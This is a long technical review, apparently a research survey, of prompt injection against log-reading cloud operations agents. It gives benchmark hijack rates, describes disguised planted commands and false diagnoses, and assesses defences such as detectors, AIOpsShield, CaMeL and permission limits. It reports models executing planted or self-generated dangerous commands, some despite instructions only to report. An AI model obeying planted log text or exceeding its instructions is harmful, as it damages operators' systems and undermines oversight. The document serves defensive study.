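- The passive prompt added that the agent should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The encouraged prompt said that the agent must use its tools and should directly execute any fix it identified.

Each model read each text five times under each prompt. This gave 160 attack trials and 50 control trials for every pairing of model and prompt.

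### Results under the active prompt

The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. The influence rate is the share of attack trials in which the model issued any dangerous command, planted or not. The table also shows how often each model issued a dangerous command on the controls and how often it noticed an attack.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous command on controls | Attack noticed |
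|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The hijack rate alone understates the risk from some models, because a command can do damage without matching the attacker's wording. Devstral copied the planted command in fewer than one trial in six but issued a dangerous command in more than half. It rarely issued one on the controls, so the planted texts probably caused most of the difference.

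Disguised commands worked better than those that openly claimed authority, as in the experiments with false diagnoses. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials but ran the command in all five when the text cited an invented procedure. Devstral's explanation for one such command was "The resolution is documented in the logs". It treated the log text as instructions, although the text's presence showed only that someone had caused it to appear there.

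Six of the eight models attempted remote code execution under the active prompt. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials each, and GPT-4o in 22. Neither Claude model attempted it under any of the three prompts.

### Telling the model not to make changes

One added instruction made a large difference. Under the passive prompt, Llama's hijack rate fell from 86.2% to 30.0%. Gemini's fell to 1.9%, and Claude Opus's and Qwen's each fell to 0.6%, or one trial in 160. The other four models never copied the planted command. No model issued a dangerous command on the controls.

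Operators can easily add such an instruction, and it makes sense for any agent that only needs to investigate. But the agent still had both tools for running commands, and only the model's compliance kept it from using them. Llama attempted remote code execution in 7 of 30 trials despite the instruction. Removing the tools would have prevented these attempts without relying on the model.

Shah does not report influence rates under the passive prompt, so readers cannot tell from the results how often a model ignored the instruction and ran a dangerous command of its own.

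The encouraged prompt had less consistent effects. GPT-4o attempted remote code execution in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, and Devstral in 19, up from 15. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, and it issued fewer dangerous commands on the controls. Shah does not explain these decreases, but small changes in wording may affect Llama in ways that have little to do with how much freedom the prompt grants.

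### Dangerous commands without an attacker

The controls show how often a model issues a dangerous command without planted text. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9 of 50 control trials (18%), slightly more than its 15.6% on the attacks. Its influence rate is therefore no evidence that planted text made dangerous commands more frequent.

The planted text still affected which commands Opus issued. In 14 of the 25 attack trials with a dangerous command, Opus copied the attacker's command exactly. The other 11 are 7% of all attack trials, well below the rate of dangerous commands on the controls. Perhaps Opus became more cautious once it suspected an attack, and made fewer risky repairs of its own. But the controls described different incidents, so this comparison is rough. A stronger design would have used each log twice, with and without the planted command.

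Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the opposite pattern. It never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials. The planted texts seem to have led Sonnet towards risky actions that the attacker had not specified. Shah did not measure whether those actions would have helped the attacker.

Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the controls, so an operator would have reason to keep it away from production systems even without an attacker. Shah suggests that models differ in whether they treat operational text as instructions or as information. For example, a model that reads an old incident report as a list of tasks, rather than as a record, may repeat repairs that were already completed.

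### Why noticing an attack was not enough

The two Claude models detected far more attacks than the others and had the lowest hijack rates. However, Opus detected more attacks than Sonnet but still copied 14 planted commands. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

The totals for the Claude models alone do not prove this. Sonnet noticed an attack in 115 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. Those add up to fewer than the 160 trials run, so every dangerous command could have come from a trial in which Sonnet noticed nothing. The same is true of Opus, and Shah does not report the overlap.

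A trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. Gemini flagged a planted command as suspicious and removed the most obviously malicious part, a web address that would have sent data to the attacker. It apparently treated the rest as a legitimate repair and ran it, which would have changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute".

A model may reject the planted command but still base its own repair on the false account of a fault that came with it. This could explain Sonnet's results, because Shah describes its dangerous commands as investigation and repair steps that the model generated itself, influenced by the planted context.

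The agent's surrounding program would also process a tool call as usual even after the model had written that a log entry looked malicious. A program could instead stop the run whenever the model reported an attack, but an attacker could then halt investigations by planting something obviously malicious. Handing the case to an engineer would therefore be safer than abandoning it.

### Weaknesses in the scoring and statistics

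Shah's program identified dangerous commands by matching them against text patterns for actions such as changing permissions, reading credentials or deleting resources. He calls this method brittle and did not validate the patterns. Pattern matching is an unreliable way to judge a command's purpose, so a command that tightens a permission might count as dangerous. The program would also miss a harmful command that matches no pattern. This uncertainty matters most for Sonnet and Opus, whose influence rates depend heavily on commands the models wrote themselves.

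Because each run stopped at the first dangerous command, the results don't show whether the model would have gone on to run the planted command. All 31 of Sonnet's trials with a dangerous command ended before this could be observed, so the share of runs in which Sonnet would eventually have copied the attacker's command could be anywhere from 0% to 19.4%. The early stop cannot lower the influence rate, because a trial counts towards that rate as soon as one dangerous command appears, although Shah says it makes the rate a lower bound.

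The confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat all 160 trials as independent. The study used 32 attack texts, and repeated trials of one text often gave the same result, as with GPT-4o's five refusals and five failures. If all five trials of each text agreed, the study would in effect have 32 observations, and the published interval for GPT-4o's hijack rate would widen from 44.5%–60.4% to roughly 35%–71%. For Sonnet, the upper limit would rise from 2.3% to about 11%.

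Repeating the same texts also weakens the comparison between Sonnet's attack trials and its controls. Its 31 dangerous trials could have come from as few as seven texts. If seven in every 32 texts lead to dangerous trials, whether or not they contain an attack, ten control texts would include none of them about 8% of the time. The planted commands are still the more likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than 50 clean control trials on separate texts would provide.

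Shah wrote all the attacks, labelled their difficulty and built the scoring program. Another author's attacks might have succeeded more often against Sonnet or less often against Llama, and wider intervals would not account for that. The results are most useful for identifying large differences, such as the one between Llama and the Claude models, and much less useful for ranking Devstral against Kimi.

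Shah also placed the texts directly in the AWS account, so the benchmark did not test whether an outsider could get them there. The examples in the paper read like messages from the service, whereas text from a visitor often appears inside a username or web address. An outsider would also find it harder to reach some of the locations, such as the output of a company's software builds. Shah notes that agents in production may have narrower tools than his did, which would limit the damage. None of the tests used a commercial debugging agent.

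### Newer models and other tests

Developers have since released more resistant models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 in agent safety, "especially in prompt injection robustness". Both Claude models in Shah's comparison had successors by November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The broadest recent comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports tests the company ran before the model's July release. It uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several developers and government AI institutes in the UK and US. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked against several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or destruction. The table gives the chance that an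 attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison and its own models performed best, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. This difference would tend to favour the competitors.

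OpenAI's own tests rank its three models in the opposite order from the Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. A model's rank evidently depends on the attacks and tasks used, so neither ranking reliably predicts how the models would perform on logs.

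Results for attacks typed directly into a chat are weak evidence of how secure log-reading assistants are. In the same tests, direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, a small fraction of the rate for hidden attacks.

Newer models do not always resist attacks better. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

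Anthropic acknowledges that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks over time. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Adding software that checks incoming content for injected instructions cut the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18%.

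Shade succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance, about 27 scenarios would have had a success. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, so the average greatly understates the risk to an operator whose system resembles one of those. However, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the target system or make so many attempts without risking detection.

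Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also cautions that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the model's changes in behaviour. Some log assistants put log entries directly into the user's message, so their developers should test this as well as logs that arrive through a tool.

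Operators may prefer a cheaper model for summarising large volumes of logs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick and repetitive work, has also improved at ignoring such commands.

The developers' published descriptions of these tests cover coding, tool use, connectors, graphical interfaces and web browsing, but do not mention cloud logs. A coding scenario might include an error log, but the developers do not publish separate rates for such cases. Results for the same model can vary widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time without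 safeguards. Its 8.8% hijack rate in Shah's tests lies between these extremes and could not have been predicted from either.

The developers' tests also focus on whether a model follows a malicious instruction, so their rates could understate the risk from false diagnoses.

One independent demonstration did use logs, though on a model that is no longer the newest. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, Tenet Security found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog, a service that stores telemetry. An attacker can use them to plant false errors in the logs, as with the exposed Sentry keys. Tenet showed that a coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, would run a malicious software package when reviewing such entries. The same model never copied a planted command in Shah's 160 attack trials, so its score of zero against 32 texts may not hold for other texts or in a different agent.

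No one appears to have published success rates for planted log text against Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or the GPT-5.6 models. Shah has released the benchmark's code, so other researchers could run the same 42 texts on those models and compare the results.

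## Tests of filtering, marking and isolating log text

Operators who do not want to depend on a model's own resistance to planted text can add defences around the model. They can use a detector to find planted text, or mark log text as data for the model, but both methods fail when a model misjudges what it reads. They can also replace visitors' words, or deny tool access to the model that reads them. These two defences rely mainly on ordinary code and can work even against text that would fool the model, but they limit what the assistant can learn from a log.

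### Detectors

A detector is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels incoming text as harmless or as an injection. In *LogJack*, Shah sent the agent's tool results through commercial filters and an open classifier from ProtectAI. Pasquini and colleagues paired their agents with three detectors and ran each on every line of output separately. The detectors missed nearly all of the planted text in both studies.

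| Detector | Planted text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | Commands in cloud logs | 1 of 32 |
| Model Armor (Google) | Commands in cloud logs | 0 of 32 |
| DeBERTa classifier (ProtectAI) | Commands in cloud logs | 1 of 32 |
| Bedrock filter (AWS) | Commands in cloud logs | No result, as it does not inspect tool results |
| PromptShields (Microsoft) | False diagnoses | 0% |
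| Prompt-Guard 2 (Meta) | False diagnoses | 0% |
| DataSentinel (a research method) | False diagnoses | 15% |

Both tests included Microsoft's detector, and the only text it caught openly announced an override. Because there were only 32 texts, the true detection rate of a detector that flagged one could be as high as about 16%, which would still be far too low to rely on.

Shah writes that the filters caught the same texts when he submitted them without the surrounding log format, but he gives no rates for that comparison. Many of the texts read like ordinary operating notes, so some filters probably missed some of them even without the log format. Still, the claim gives operators a good reason to test a detector on their own log lines before they trust a vendor's published rate. Google told Shah that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover ways around such filters.

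Pasquini and colleagues report that none of their three detectors flagged a clean line. Two of them flagged nothing at all, so their lack of false alarms is little evidence that they can tell clean lines from malicious ones. ProtectAI's classifier flagged one of Shah's harmless controls. False alarms matter because of the volume of logs. A detector that wrongly flagged one line in 10,000 would raise 100 alarms per million lines.

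A weak detector might still be useful as an alarm. The attack on SocialNet left 29 planted records. If a detector had an independent 15% chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one about 99% of the time. But the records all carry much the same payload, so a detector would tend to catch most of them or none, and its chance of catching at least one could be much closer to 15%.

### Marking untrusted text

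Marking leaves the visitor's words in place and labels them as data for the model. When Pandey and Bhujang put log fields between tags, planted text succeeded less often, but the tags did not stop it completely. Marking is much weaker against an attacker who revises each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks raised the success rate against two marking and prompting methods from as low as 1% to above 95%.

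Checks in ordinary code have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a program that checked each answer before delivery prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. However, protecting a known secret is easier than judging a repair. A program can search an answer for a particular password, but it has no comparable string to search for when an assistant recommends a harmful downgrade.

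Developers can also give untrusted text a separate input channel, or train the model to ignore instructions that arrive there. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested both approaches against web pages with hidden requests for private data, and some attacks still worked. The attack success rate fell to 0% when one model planned the tool calls without seeing the page and another summarised the page without access to the secret. This result only partly applies to log assistants because a model that reads production logs may find private data and planted text in the same records.

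An attacker may imitate marks inside the text, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that the software around the model record the source of each piece of text when a tool returns it, and keep that record where the agent cannot change it. A planted line written to look like an administrator's message would then still be labelled as part of a visitor's request. However, if the software condenses many steps of an investigation into one summary and gives it the lowest trust level of any input, a single line from a visitor makes the whole summary untrusted. The paper suggests summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, which would suit an assistant that reads deployment records as well as web logs.

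### Replacing visitors' words with labels

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a program that removes visitors' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. They argue that this approach suits log data better than web pages or documents, because an application writes a limited set of record types, most have a regular structure, and engineers can usually diagnose a fault without the visitor's exact words.

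The operator sets up the shield before deploying the agent:

1. A crawler lists the application's pages, forms and other entry points, and the operator adds any it missed.
2. A second program sends a unique, harmless marker string through every input it can find, including requests designed to cause errors.
3. The shield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capital letters or in a common encoding.
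4. For each type of record that contains the marker, the shield derives a template that separates the fixed wording from the values that change. It classes the values that contained the marker as untrusted.

For records with a strict structure, such as JSON, a program derives the template directly. For looser text, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against later records. The marker doesn't represent the range of text visitors might type, so the shield gives the model five copies of the record, each with the marker replaced by a different random string drawn from all printable characters. The model must write one pattern that matches all five. A program tests the pattern and returns an error message until the pattern works. The researchers still advise having a person check the results. Outsiders cannot influence this stage, because the records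 contain only the operator's own test requests.

When the agent later requests telemetry, the shield compares the data with its templates and replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number. The invented example below shows one type of record at both stages.

```
Test record:      level=warning message="User MARKER-01 is not registered"
Template:         level=warning message="User [username: untrusted] is not registered"
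Later record:     level=warning message="User SAMPLE-TEXT-D is not registered"
The agent reads:  level=warning message="User Username#12 is not registered"
```

The agent can see that someone used an unregistered name, but the name never reaches the model. The shield gives the same text the same label every time, even in later investigations, so the agent can tell whether 300 failures involved one username or 300. The original log does not change, so an engineer can look up what the visitor wrote.

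The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated their attacks against agents behind the shield, and none succeeded. The shield removed every payload before the agent could read it, so the result does not depend on a model detecting the payloads.

However, this test of coverage favoured the shield, which finds inputs with the same crawler and request generator that the researchers built for the attack. Any input these tools missed would have been missing from both the templates and the attacks. A rerun with a different attack tool would give better evidence of how many inputs the setup overlooks.

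To measure how much the shield reduced the agent's usefulness, the researchers compared attack-free benchmark runs with and without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without it. The results differed on only one of the 12 tasks.

These figures show that the shield did not badly disrupt the agent, but they cannot rule out a loss on harder work. Without the shield, the agent failed five of the tasks every time, including every task that asked for the cause of a fault, so those tasks could not reveal any harm from the shield. The benchmark runs also covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a misconfigured network port. Both appear to lie in the operator's own configuration, so text written by visitors would not help the agent much with them.

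### What the shield assumes

The defence requires the setup to find every place where a visitor's text can enter the telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the operator has the advantage, because the operator can read the source code and the attacker usually can't. But the attacker needs only one place that the operator missed. The operator would also have to repeat the setup to keep the templates current whenever a new release adds a form or rewords an error message.

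The shield replaces text only in records that match a template, so it lets a record through unchanged if the setup never produced one like it. Withholding every unrecognised record would be safer, but an unfamiliar error message is often the most informative line in an incident. A compromise might be to let through the fixed parts that a program can identify with confidence, such as the time and the service name, and leave the rest for an engineer to read.

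A further assumption is that a program can separate the visitor's words from the application's. The separation succeeded for every affected record in the three test applications. However, the researchers acknowledge that some software writes messages without a structure that patterns or schemas can capture, and that they cannot guarantee a generated pattern is correct for all inputs.

The assumption that visitors' text has little diagnostic value is wrong for some incidents. Suppose a search page crashes whenever someone enters a name with a particular accented letter. With the shield in place, the agent would see different numbered labels before each crash and could conclude that certain searches cause it, but it could not see what those searches have in common. An engineer could open the original log and notice the letter, so the shield is workable as long as the agent passes such cases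 to an engineer instead of guessing.

The shield is harder to use in security work, because an analyst who suspects SQL injection needs to see the submitted text as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems for security operations too, possibly with worse consequences, but the shield would remove much of the text those systems are meant to examine. A conventional detection rule could partly solve this by inspecting the original value and attaching its result to the label. The agent would then read, for example, that Path#31 matched a rule for SQL injection.

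AIOpsShield also protects only telemetry, so it does not defend against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools or other sources of information.

### A reading model without tools

Another approach lets a model read the visitor's words but gives it no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a consequential action once a model has read it.

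One of the six, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the operator's request and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can only return an answer. The privileged model never receives that answer but can refer to it by a variable name, and ordinary software fills in the value when a tool needs it.

The privileged model can forward a summary to an engineer without reading it, but it has to know something about the fault to choose a repair. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore let the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain a sentence from the attacker. The researchers also limit the length of any list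 of values the quarantined model passes on, so that nobody can spell out a message in numbers.

They tested the design on three tasks. The table compares ordinary agents with agents that used it.

| Task | Success at the task, ordinary | Success at the task, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
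| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Performance did not drop on the first two tasks, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the agent needs from the untrusted text. On bug fixing, which is much closer to incident diagnosis, the agent solved 81 of 180 problems, down from 123. Its quarantined model read the bug report, explored a copy of the code, and returned a bug category, an estimated fix size, and a list of suspicious files and line numbers. The researchers needed considerable trial and error to choose these fields. They attribute the drop to the importance of natural language in real bug reports.

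The zeros in the last column measure resistance to planted commands, such as a request to create an extra file. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception. An attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a wrong number or category.

That still leaves log assistants open to part of the false-diagnosis attack. Suppose the quarantined model may return only a type of fault, the name of a service and a count of errors. The payload from the SocialNet attack might lead it to return "outdated software" and "web server". But the handoff has no field for the attacker's package source, so the acting model would probably upgrade the server from the company's usual source. That would waste time but not install malware. A false claim about a security setting could do more harm. If the list of faults included "security setting too strict", the acting model might weaken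 the setting on its own.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant that gives each document to a separate quarantined model and then combines the results. A planted document can change only its own result, so in a product recommender, one planted review can't affect how the system reads the others. The protection would be weaker for logs, since the attacker may have caused most of the errors under investigation. A hundred failed requests from one visitor would produce a hundred results, enough to dominate a simple count. Counting each network address once would help, although an attacker may use several.

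### Plans written before the model reads the logs

An assistant can also choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In the design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the model turns the operator's request into a fixed list of tool calls, so text that arrives later cannot add a call.

It can still change what those calls do. In the researchers' example, an assistant has to send today's calendar to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can alter the message. The researchers also warn that commands that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, an assistant with permission to find and move files might move private ones to a shared drive.

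A plan may contain branches, such as reading the deployment history if the web server has the most errors and reading the network records otherwise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it "branch steering" when untrusted data determines which branch runs. The attacker can choose only among actions that the operator put in the plan, so the danger depends on what those actions are. The harm can range from wasted time, if the assistant reads the wrong log, to an outage, if it restarts a database.

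According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), this approach works for web tasks in which untrusted data only fills in values or selects a branch, but it cannot support tasks whose steps have to come from the untrusted content, such as reading one's email and doing whatever the messages request. Incident diagnosis falls somewhere between the two. The assistant should not follow instructions in a log, but what it finds in one log often determines which record it should read next.

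Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see a similar difficulty for assistants that answer questions from databases. If the model never reads the query results, text planted in the database cannot influence it, but it also can't judge whether the results answer the question or whether it needs another query. An assistant that investigates logs would have the same limitation if it never read its query results.

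### CaMeL and the tracking of values

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and a record of where each value came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that the record is necessary because separating the planning model from the quarantined one protects the choice of tools but not the data they receive, which an attacker may still manipulate.

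Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to find out why a shop's website is failing, and to restart the web server if it has run out of memory. With CaMeL, the work would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the request and the available tools, but no logs. It writes a short program that fetches the logs, asks for the likely cause, reads the server's memory use, and restarts the server if that figure is above a limit.
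2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. The interpreter gives the logs to the quarantined model and stores its answer as a variable. Tags on the variable record the sources of the value and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the call's arguments against policies that the developer has written.

A payload that recommends a new package source has no effect on the server here, because the program has no installation step. If the engineer had asked for an upgrade, the program might have taken the download address from the logs. A policy could then block the call, because the address would be tagged as coming from a record that visitors can write to.

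The tags stay with a value as the program passes it on. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model extracts an email address from an untrusted message, and the address remains untrusted when the program uses it as a recipient. The paper also proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that still tests as trusted. This guarantee depends on the data being tagged correctly at the start. If an application mixes a visitor's words into its own error message, an operator has to tag the whole message as untrusted or first separate the visitor's words from the rest.

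*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that under CaMeL, planted text cannot add a tool call but can make the quarantined model's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In the example above, the restart depends on a memory measurement, which a visitor cannot write text into. If the restart had depended on the quarantined model's answer instead, a convincing lie could have caused it. The engineer may also read that answer in the final report. CaMeL would therefore offer little protection for a summariser, whose only output is the report.

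CaMeL can greatly increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured this increase when an agent operated a computer through its screen. With CaMeL, input rose by 64%, from 1.8 million to 2.95 million tokens, and output rose about 35-fold, from 13,000 to 456,000. The defended runs allowed five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase. Screen control also differs a good deal from querying logs, so the figures are only a rough guide to the increase for an assistant that reads logs.

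Small models may be unable to write the program that CaMeL needs. In case studies from *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a rival defence for such models, CaMeL with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made 30 model calls on a harmless task without using any tools. With another small model, Granite-4.2-8B, it produced no code. In a banking test with planted text, the undefended agent sent money to the attacker, while CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. These are selected cases from a competitor, so they don't show how often CaMeL fails with small models. They are still relevant to operators who want to use a cheap model to read large volumes of logs.

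Tracking values can also reduce how often agents need human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents that ask a person to approve actions. Those that tracked the flow of information asked only when a call failed a policy check. They needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an agent without tracking, and completed the same share of tasks. Fewer requests might lead reviewers to read each one more carefully, although the comparison did not measure that.

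Many companies would use one agent to investigate and another to make repairs. The investigator's report then becomes part of the second agent's instructions, so a planted diagnosis could influence an action at this stage too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to this arrangement by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions that the second agent's planning model reads. The second agent can still receive the data as tagged values.

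### Whether these designs suit open-ended incidents

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that such defences would work for incident response. They write that methods based on policies or expected behaviour, such as CaMeL, do not extend easily to multi-stage tasks with loosely defined goals. They argue this from the nature of incident response and did not test it.

Their own example suggests that the objection is too strong for routine alerts. An operator could have written the SocialNet agent's sequence of queries in advance, for use with any alert about failed requests. The objection is more convincing for unfamiliar faults, where each query depends on what the last one found, and for choosing a repair.

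The table gives a rough assessment by type of incident, inferred from how the designs work because none of the tests above evaluated CaMeL or a handoff of fixed fields on incident diagnosis.

| Incident | Replacing visitors' text | Reader limited to fixed fields | Plan fixed in advance, including CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault with a written repair procedure | Good | Good | Good |
| Unfamiliar fault in the operator's configuration | Good | Fair; the list may not include the cause | Poor; later steps depend on earlier findings |
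| Crash caused by unusual input | Poor; the label hides the clue | Fair, if a field can describe the input | Fair, if the plan includes a close look at the input |
| Suspected intrusion | Poor; the text is evidence | Fair; a field can name the type of attack | Fair for routine checks, poor for a long investigation |

*Kaer* (2026) is one of two recent designs that try to allow for unfamiliar faults. It starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The agent that met the failure may have read hostile text, so it can report the reason only as a value from a small set. For a log assistant, the set might include "no records found" and "permission denied". The planner could then try another source without reading any text that a visitor wrote. But a step can succeed and still return something unexpected, and this kind of report would not pass that finding to the planner.

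*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design that lets more information through. One agent explores the untrusted material freely and sends short hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. The developer limits how much the hints can contain. In tests on software repair and other tasks, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks. Raising the limit made the agent more useful but less secure, so an operator could set a higher limit for a test system than for a payment service. The design has no formal guarantee, and according to the paper, stronger attacks might defeat it. A false diagnosis such as "Outdated web server, upgrade it" is also short enough to fit in almost any hint.

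Operators can combine these methods, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. An agent could work from sanitised logs by default and ask a quarantined model about an original value only when its label seems important. The quarantined model might choose its answer from a fixed list, with options such as "contains an unusual character" or "resembles an SQL command". This would recover some of the evidence that AIOpsShield removes without passing free text from the log to the acting agent. A visitor could still influence that answer, so any repair that depends on it would still need a limit on the agent's permissions.

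## Privilege limits and approval of changes in current products

Limiting an assistant's permissions can stop a harmful change even when text planted in the logs misleads the model. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer such limits in their log-reading assistants, and all three ask people to approve at least some changes. Their documentation describes which settings exist and which are on by default, but it reports no test attacks against those settings, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

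### Three products and their defaults

Until August 2026, the native tools of AWS DevOps Agent could open tickets and support cases but could not change cloud resources. On 25 August, AWS added directed actions, operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or modify resources stay off until the operator enables them. Planted text can't start a directed action by itself, but it can influence the repair plan that an engineer then asks the agent to carry out.

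| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Gemini Cloud Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One role per account for reading, another for changes | Its own managed identity, or an administrator's permissions for one operation | The user's own in chat, a separate agent identity for background work |
| Default permissions | Read-only | None until the operator assigns resource groups, then Reader or Privileged | The user's own in chat, only telemetry and logs in the background |
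| Approval | Every directed action that makes a change | Azure changes in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode | Every change requested in chat |
| Records | A journal of the agent's steps, plus AWS's account activity log | An audit of the agent's actions | Google Cloud's audit logs |
| Prompt injection | Lists safeguards and customers' duties | Absent from the guides to permissions and run modes | Covered in a guide to Google Cloud's MCP tools |

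Microsoft sets each new Azure SRE Agent to Review mode, in which it asks before changing Azure resources. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, and the agent-wide setting applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own. An operator who sees "Review" in the agent's settings could wrongly assume that it covers all plans and tasks. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so operators may have to change a default to follow its advice.

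In Google's chat panel, the assistant has the same permissions as its user, so a poisoned log entry is more dangerous when an administrator asks about it than when an engineer with narrow access does. For background work, Google Cloud uses the separate identity, which cannot read databases or storage unless an administrator allows it. Background investigations do not support alerts based on log entries, so an outsider cannot start the assistant by triggering one. A burst of failed requests might still start it by triggering an alert based on a metric.

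AWS is the most explicit of the three about planted text. It says the models behind its agent have classifiers that detect and prevent prompt injection, but gives no detection rate. It also makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data. The logs of a public website can't meet that condition because visitors write part of them. The operator would have to remove the visitors' text or leave those logs unconnected, which would defeat much of the agent's purpose.

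To defend against indirect prompt injection, Google Cloud recommends using its Model Armor filter and limiting what an agent can access. Model Armor caught none of the 32 planted texts in Shah's test, so limiting access is probably the more useful measure.

### What each limit stops

A read-only role prevents the agent from changing resources through the cloud provider's API. It works even if the model ignores its instructions, as some models in Shah's tests did when given a "do not execute" prompt. AWS advises operators to list specific permitted actions instead of using wildcards, since a wildcard that covers a whole service can allow actions that change resources. The role restricts only requests made under that identity, so an agent connected to a code repository may still be able to write there.

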